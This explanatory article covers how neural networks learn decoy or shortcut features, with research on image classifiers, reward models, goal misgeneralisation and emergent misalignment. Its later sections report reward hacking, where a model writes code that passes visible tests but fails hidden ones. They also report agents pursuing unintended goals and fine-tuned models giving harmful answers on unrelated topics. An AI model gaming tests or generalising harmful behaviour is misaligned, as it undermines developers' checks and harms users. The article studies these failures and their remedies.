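For up to about 70 photographs, the shortest description of the labels is a list of them. Beyond that, the shortest description uses the tag, and from about 6,800 photographs it uses the person. The switch from the tag to the person would come at about 24,000 photographs if the tag were right 99% of the time, and would never come if the tag were always right.

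More data therefore increases the pressure to learn the person rule, provided the new photographs include some where the tag is wrong. Nobody has to label the decoy. Ten times as many photographs from an archive where the tag is never wrong would not help. Pretraining instead reduces the number of bits the network still needs to learn the person rule. If a pretrained network needed only 300 more bits to recognise people, it would switch to that rule at about 870 photographs.

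Marty and colleagues tested the account on digits. The label was whether a digit was 5 or higher, and colour matched the label in 75% of the training pictures. As they enlarged the training set, the networks switched from using colour to using shape at about the predicted size. Across experiments that varied how reliable or complex the features were, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

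To estimate how many bits a rule takes, the researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They counted the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had fully learned the feature. The estimate therefore also reflects how easy the architecture and gradient descent make the feature to learn. The result shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network relies on when both are present, but it doesn't show that networks literally search for the shortest description.

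The account is also consistent with the slab experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which networks still relied on the simple, less reliable feature after training on 40,000 examples. With that feature, the labels of the 10% of examples in the ambiguous band take about one bit each to encode, or 4,000 bits in total. If the complex rule takes more than 4,000 bits to describe, the simple feature still gives the shorter description.

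More data can also make a network less reliable under new conditions. Marty and colleagues built a second task in which the digit's shape matched the label in 85% of the pictures. Red meant a high digit and green a low one in half of the pictures, and the reverse in the other half. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which colour code applied. A network that had memorised all 100 watermark patterns could combine them with the colours to predict every label.

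Suppose the shape rule takes 2,000 bits and the watermark rule 20,000. The shape rule needs another 0.61 bits per label, so the watermark rule takes fewer bits in total above about 29,500 pictures. Consistent with this, the networks relied most on shape when the dataset was medium-sized and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. They switched later when there were more patterns to memorise. Limiting the data can therefore protect against a decoy that is more predictive than the object but harder to learn, although a developer would need to know about the decoy to choose the limit.

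The experiments used only small, fully connected networks and coloured digits. The theory also compares rules that use one feature at a time and switch abruptly, but the trained networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch.

### Object features that the network has but does not use

A network that relies on a decoy may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then tested it on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

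| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, even the network that had never seen an exception recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. On ordinary pictures, its score was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had information about the bird, but the background outweighed it.

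Low accuracy on the worst group can come from an unfamiliar background as well as from a decoy. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it did about as badly on ordinary pictures as the network trained with a 95% match.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the bird was the decoy. When bird and background matched in 95% of training images, accuracy on the worst group was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the bird. So the network relies partly on the decoy, whether that is the background or the bird.

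This network was pretrained, so it may have had its bird features from the start. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network from random weights on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half of each picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the decoy. The lower half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They then froze the network and fitted a new last layer to its features, using pictures in which the two halves were unrelated.

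When the decoy was right 95% or 99% of the time, the new last layer recognised the lower half almost as well as a network trained without a decoy. When the decoy was always right, the original network scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still gave high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

A successful readout doesn't prove that the network learned the object during training, because features learned for one task may also work for another. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the upper digits alone and then fitted a new last layer for the lower half. It reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. With a perfect decoy, the network trained on the joined pictures clearly beat this control on digits (99%), but not on clothing or vehicles. Exceptions to the decoy therefore seem to affect whether a network learns the object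 at all, and 1% was enough in these tests.

These findings led to a remedy called deep feature reweighting, which works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer, which combines the network's features into a score.
3. Collect a small set of other pictures in which the decoy and the label are unrelated.
4. Fit a new last layer to those pictures, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

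The remedy leaves ordinary training unchanged, but someone must know what the decoy is and label a small set of examples for it. The remedy challenges the strong version of the premise, that once the network has learned the decoy, too little training pressure remains for it to learn the object at all.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for several remedies, as Kirichenko and colleagues report it. In MultiNLI (the sentence pairs also known as MNLI), the decoy is the presence of negation words:

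| Method | Decoy labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Subsampling | training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
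| New last layer | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Training a new last layer worked about as well as Group DRO, which needs far more labels. But it reduced average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the background is a useful clue when it usually matches the bird.

The new last layer worked less well when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to a balanced set of training pictures instead of a balanced set of new ones. This is probably because the network had memorised some of the exceptions in the training set, so its features for them are a poor guide to how it handles new exceptions.

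Qiu and colleagues measured how retraining changes the last layer. In one of their networks, the average weight on units for the object was initially 1.6 times the average weight on units for the decoy. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, while retraining it on the original, unbalanced data with the same kind of penalty raised it only to 3.6. On Waterbirds, they found 135 units that mattered for recognising birds, 72 that mattered for backgrounds and only six that mattered for both.

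Retraining the last layer cannot separate features that the earlier layers have mixed. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto malignant pictures to create the missing group.

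| Test group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The network now recognised more of the malignant lesions but wrongly flagged many more benign ones. Activation heatmaps suggested that some units responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new last layer kept some of these mixed units.

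Le and colleagues conclude that the remedy does not remove all reliance on the decoy, but their figures could have other explanations. Before retraining, the network did no worse on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without, so the patch was probably not the main reason it missed them. Malignant lesions made up only 12% of the training pictures, and training on a balanced set makes any classifier more likely to answer "malignant". After retraining, the network did better on pictures with patches in both classes. Perhaps the new last layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the remedy introduced a new decoy.

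Retraining the last layer also cannot add features the network never learned. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the birds at all. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to pictures without their usual textures, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%. When the whole network was trained on such pictures, the share was 81.4%.

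### Marking what the network should ignore

If people know where the decoy is, they can tell the network not to use it. Ross and colleagues had people mark irrelevant pixels and added a penalty to the loss:

loss = log-loss + λ₁ × (sum over marked pixels of slope²) + a small penalty on large weights

Here the slope is how fast the sum of the network's log-probabilities over the classes changes as that pixel changes, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty undermines the premise that detecting the tag lowers the loss, because it offsets what the network gains by using the tag.

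On the small colour images with two equally good rules, the researchers had to mark only about 5% of the examples to make the network switch from the corner pixels to the top row. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough. With a weaker penalty or fewer marks, the network often learned a mixture of both rules.

They also proposed a version for when nobody knows the decoy in advance. One trains a network, marks the pixels it is most sensitive to, and trains a second network that has to avoid relying on them. Repeating this produces a series of networks that use different rules. An expert can then pick the one with the most sensible rule, but must be able to recognise the decoy to do so. On the colour images, the second network found the other rule, and the third did no better than chance because no good rule remained.

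A small slope does not guarantee that the network ignores a pixel. Suppose a pixel x is 0 without the tag and 1 with it, and the network computes

30 × [max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.6)]

The slope is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so there is no penalty, even though the output rises from 0 to 6 when the tag appears. A penalty on slopes works reliably only if the network's output changes smoothly between the values that occur in training.

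Heo and colleagues responded to this weakness by training the network to give the right answer even when the marked pixels vary, which tests the effect of larger changes directly. Their method still needs the marks. They found that combining it with an earlier penalty on explanations worked better than either approach alone.

The simplest way to remove a copyright tag is to crop the corner or cover it with random pixels in every training photograph. This is harder for a decoy that overlaps the object or has no area of its own, such as the brightness of the whole picture.

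### Suppressing one decoy can strengthen another

Photographs usually contain more than one decoy. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studied this problem with UrbanCars, a collection of pictures in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. It also added a watermark to ImageNet pictures and found that the watermark affected nearly every modern vision model. Existing remedies often reduced reliance on one decoy but increased reliance on another. Large pretrained models also had trouble with multiple decoys, whatever their architecture or training data.

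For example, suppose a linear classifier has three equally strong inputs, for the person, the tag and the background, and all three agree in training. The smallest weights that give every photograph a margin of 1 are one third each. If a penalty forces the tag's weight to zero, the other two rise to one half each, so the classifier relies more on the person but also more on the background.

Rebalancing can even create a decoy. Suppose 4% of the photographs with people and 4% of those without were taken on a beach, so a beach doesn't help predict the label. Suppose also that all the beach photographs of people are among the 250 photographs of people that have no tag, and make up 80% of those 250. Rebalancing for the tag gives these 250 half the total weight of the photographs with people. Beach photographs then make up 40% of the weight among photographs with people, but can still make up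 only 4% among those without.

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* proposes Last Layer Ensemble, a method that trains several last layers on shared features, each to resist a different kind of decoy. Like the other remedies that rely on labels or marks, it can protect only against the kinds of decoy its designers thought of.

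## Does the same thing happen in language models and in agents trained by reward?

Language models and agents trained by reward can also learn decoy features. When two features fit the training data equally well, a pretrained language model tends to learn the one that is easier given what it already represents. That feature may be the language a text is written in rather than its content. Some other cases only look similar, such as a model that exploits a badly written test.

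### Spanish code and English prose

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and developers often then fine-tune it for a particular task. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories labeled only X and Y. Every X passage was in Spanish and contained code, and every Y passage was English prose, so the model could sort them perfectly by language or by the presence of code. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it sorted by language.

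They then set 37 features against each other in pairs. The features included confident wording, false statements, flattery, a single planted word and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters. Of the possible pairs, 663 were usable, and training on each pair in both combinations gave 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both categories so that the topic gave no clue to the category.

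For each contest, they gave the fine-tuned model passages on which features A and B pointed to different answers. They measured how far it favoured A's answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and averaged this over the two kinds of conflicting passage. The average D is positive if the model follows A and negative if it follows B. A single number s for each feature, its feature strength, was enough to predict D fairly well:

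D ≈ s_A − s_B

As with chess ratings, the difference determines the odds. A difference of 5 means the model gives the stronger feature's answer odds of about 150 to 1.

The researchers calculated feature strength from the contests themselves, so the stronger feature wins partly by definition. To test whether the strengths predict new contests, they left out one pair and calculated the strengths from the rest. They predicted the winner of the missing pair correctly 92.4% of the time. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases. The ranking was similar in four other language models.

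For a linear readout of the frozen model, there is an independent measure of strength. Suppose feature A shifts the model's average internal activity by a vector a, and feature B shifts it by b. If the two always occur together in training, the simplest readout points along a + b. A passage with A but not B then gets a score proportional to

(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

Training therefore favors the feature that shifts the activity more. The copyright tag calculation involved the same square, so half the strength gave a quarter of the score. The size of the shift matched the strengths well for readouts but much less well for fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models easily learned a single planted word, even though one word barely changes the average over a passage.

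The researchers also put labelled examples into the prompt without changing any weights. The model's preferences were about six times weaker than with fine-tuning, but their ranking still correlated at about 0.63 with the fine-tuning ranking. Part of the preference is therefore already in the pretrained model.

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies may therefore learn tone instead if the lies in its training data also differ in tone. In a model with 27 billion weights, harmful advice became more competitive, but the other three features that matter for safety (lying, flattery and a text's references to itself as an AI) gained less.

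Exceptions helped here too. When the researchers added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, such as English code labeled as code, the model also classified the other combination correctly in 69% of cases. However, it failed systematically when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data, whereas in the calculation for the tag the share determines how much push remains. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped in most fine-tuning runs.

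AI tools carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they give their overall account about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages. Some results were also irregular. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuned models gave nearly every passage the same answer. For some pairs of features, which one the model relied on depended on how their values were paired.

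Still, this is the closest match to the decoy mechanism in a language model, because two rules fit the data and the model consistently learns the easier one. The experiment did not track the weaker feature during training, so it does not show whether learning the stronger feature slowed the learning of the weaker one.

### Decoys in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one, then use its scores to train the language model. The standard loss is the same log-loss as for the photographs, except that the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Length or formatting can be a decoy, like the tag, if people have chosen longer or tidier answers more often.

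Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features by editing answers. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of human preferences, differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and for vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

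The models chose the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a decoy because people liked the lists too. The models' choices differed from people's on only 12.6% of these pairs.

Jargon is a better example. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A model with no other information about the answers should score the one with jargon only log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 higher. In the edited pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did.

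This test shows whether jargon raises or lowers a reward model's score, but not by how much. Since the two answers are otherwise alike, even a tiny bonus for jargon could decide every pair. The test therefore doesn't show that a reward model would score a bad answer full of jargon above a good plain one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature and the chosen one did not. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

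| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery and agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. The two increases came from overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models had rated lists about as highly as people did and flattery somewhat less highly than people did.

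Length is harder to classify as a decoy because a longer answer often contains more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from information by using mathematics questions, where lengthening a correct answer doesn't make it more correct. It counts a preference for length as a fault only if extra words raise the score without changing correctness. The paper also notes that existing corrections for length often go too far and reduce performance.

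Removing one cue can make a model rely more on another, as happened with image networks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, and that suppressing their reliance on length is most likely to make them favor flattery and expressed confidence more. It also cites earlier research in which two methods for reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

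Reward models have picked up some decoys, plausibly because of the imbalance in their training data. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure whether jargon is easier to learn than the quality of an answer. People's choices are also noisy, so a superficial cue can improve predictions even for a model that has learned to judge quality well. The best support for the idea that ease of learning matters comes from a smaller check in the feature-strength experiment, in which reward models followed the same ranking as the classifiers.

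### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

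When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had picked up the wall as its decoy, while the actor had picked up the direction "right".

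The success rate alone can hide this failure because a moved coin often lies on the agent's path. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

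Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. That was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never found one in training.

CoinRun resembles a tag that is always right. "Go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favours the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues say that going right appears to be easier to learn, but they infer this from the result. Two of their other experiments, both in mazes, say more about ease:

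- Agents learned to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. They relied on the decoy even after it had become less reliable than the cheese itself.
- Agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89% of the time. This fits the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image networks.

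The first result has another possible explanation, since going to the corner is also a sensible way to start looking for cheese that is usually nearby.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and an agent that always goes to the corner gets a reward of 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with this agent. The paper's theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is likely, and it includes no assumption about which goal is easier to learn.

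Their remedy uses regret, which is the best possible reward in a maze minus the reward the agent gets. In the example, the corner agent has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in the exceptions. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them, so the exceptions become common as long as the agent ignores the cheese. Group DRO works similarly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot pursue the wrong goal in this way. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on random mazes, though it sometimes failed. Nobody has to name the decoy in advance, but the second program must be able to create the exceptions, and the reward in them must be correct.

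### Exploiting a faulty test

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its developers did not intend. For example, if a coding task rewards any program that passes the visible tests, a model can write a program that returns the expected answers for those tests and fails on everything else.

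A model that exploits a faulty test may still be able to write the correct program, and may even recognise that the developers do not want the shortcut. Better tests correct this, but more varied tasks do not if their tests have the same loophole, because the exploit then lowers the loss on every task. With a faulty test, the training signal itself rewards the wrong result, whereas in the tag example the labels were right but the network used the wrong evidence to predict them.

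Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning on tasks where this kind of cheating was possible. They counted a program as reward hacking if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Ordinary training led to hacking in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. When they added a penalty for moving away from the answers of a chosen reference version of the model, hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains from reinforcement learning.

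So the model could learn to solve the tasks without the exploit. This does not establish that the hacking model used the exploit knowingly, because the hidden tests show only that a program is wrong. To tell a knowing exploit from a failure to learn, one could prompt the same trained model for a general solution. If it can write one, the failure lies in what it has learned to aim for. Otherwise, the case is closer to a network that detects tags but not people.

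### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with code, while the original model gave none. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

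The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. In those examples, following the user's request explains the flawed code, and the model can already follow requests. Without such a request, the easiest rule to learn may be a general tendency to cause harm, which is broad, whereas the tag is a small detail.

A simple calculation shows how the broad rule could win. Suppose fine-tuning on harmful medical advice can change two weights, both starting at zero. The weight u promotes harmful answers on every subject, and v promotes them only on medical questions. The model already has a strong general representation of harmful advice, so each unit of u adds 3 to the score for a harmful medical answer, while each unit of v adds 1. The aim is to raise that score by 10:

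| Solution | u | v | Sum of squared changes | Rise on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Broad only | 3.33 | 0 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Smallest change | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

In this linear example, gradient descent finds the smallest change because it always moves u three times as far as v. Nine tenths of the effect then carries over to other subjects. Training does not penalize this, since every example is a medical question.

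Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the general solution needed a smaller change in the weights and was more stable than one confined to the training subject. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the spread of misbehaviour by penalising departures from the original model's answers, but it spread again after a little more training without the penalty. In the example above, the size of the weight change and the speed of learning go together, though they are different measures.

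Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. No run fitted the training data as well as the others while keeping the learned behaviour from spreading clearly as far beyond that data. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

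A narrower solution does exist, though. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice and measured how often they gave it inside and outside the training subject. They converted each rate p into z, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The results then fell close to a line:

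z outside = α + β × (z inside)

The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. When trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, all five models followed roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model also learned less.

Restricting which layers could change did alter the slope, which was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 90%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 10% would rise to about 32% with the steeper slope and 21% with the shallower one. The effect of this restriction depends on the behaviour, since excessive agreement with the user spread about equally whichever layers changed.

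The fine-tuning method may contribute to the spread, but it does not seem to be the main cause. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which limits each change in the weights to a small number of independent directions, called its rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that this limit leaves too little room for a new skill, so the model amplifies a harmful personality it already has. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as he expected, but the rate was only about 2%, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found nearly the same slopes at every rank they tried and without LoRA.

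Researchers still disagree about how far the broad rule extends. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 prompts from ordinary conversations was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing only the format of the fine-tuning data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

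They also compared the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless answers in the fine-tuned models. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The researchers conclude that the models do not simply switch to an evil personality.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues offer some support for a shared component. They fine-tuned 120 models under different opening instructions and found that behaviour spread further when the instruction produced internal activity close to the model's default. Before some runs, they trained a model to answer under a "playful" instruction as it would by default. Reward hacking learned under that instruction then spread almost completely to other instructions. The two sets of results are compatible if a fine-tuned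 model has a broad rule whose influence weakens with distance. In the example with two weights, u would add 9 to the score on similar subjects but perhaps only 2 on distant ones.

Decoy features can mislead even this research. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misaligned model that a few good examples seemed to realign almost at once. This was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the quick recovery disappeared, and they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

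In emergent misalignment, as with decoys, several rules fit the training data, and the model learns the one that takes the least change. But this broad rule includes the narrow one, so the model still learns the task it was trained on, and no feature is deprived of the gradient it needs. The model fails by also applying the behaviour where nobody asked for it.

Adding exceptions helps here too. In the example with two weights, safe answers on other subjects would push u back to zero, so the model would rely on v alone. Kaczér and colleagues tried this on real models by mixing harmless conversations into the fine-tuning data. Randomly chosen conversations had only a moderate effect and made the models less coherent. Choosing conversations that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and leaving out refusals, gave the best overall results of the methods they compared.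 Penalizing departures from the original model also prevented the spread, but it interfered with learning harmless tasks that required new behaviour.
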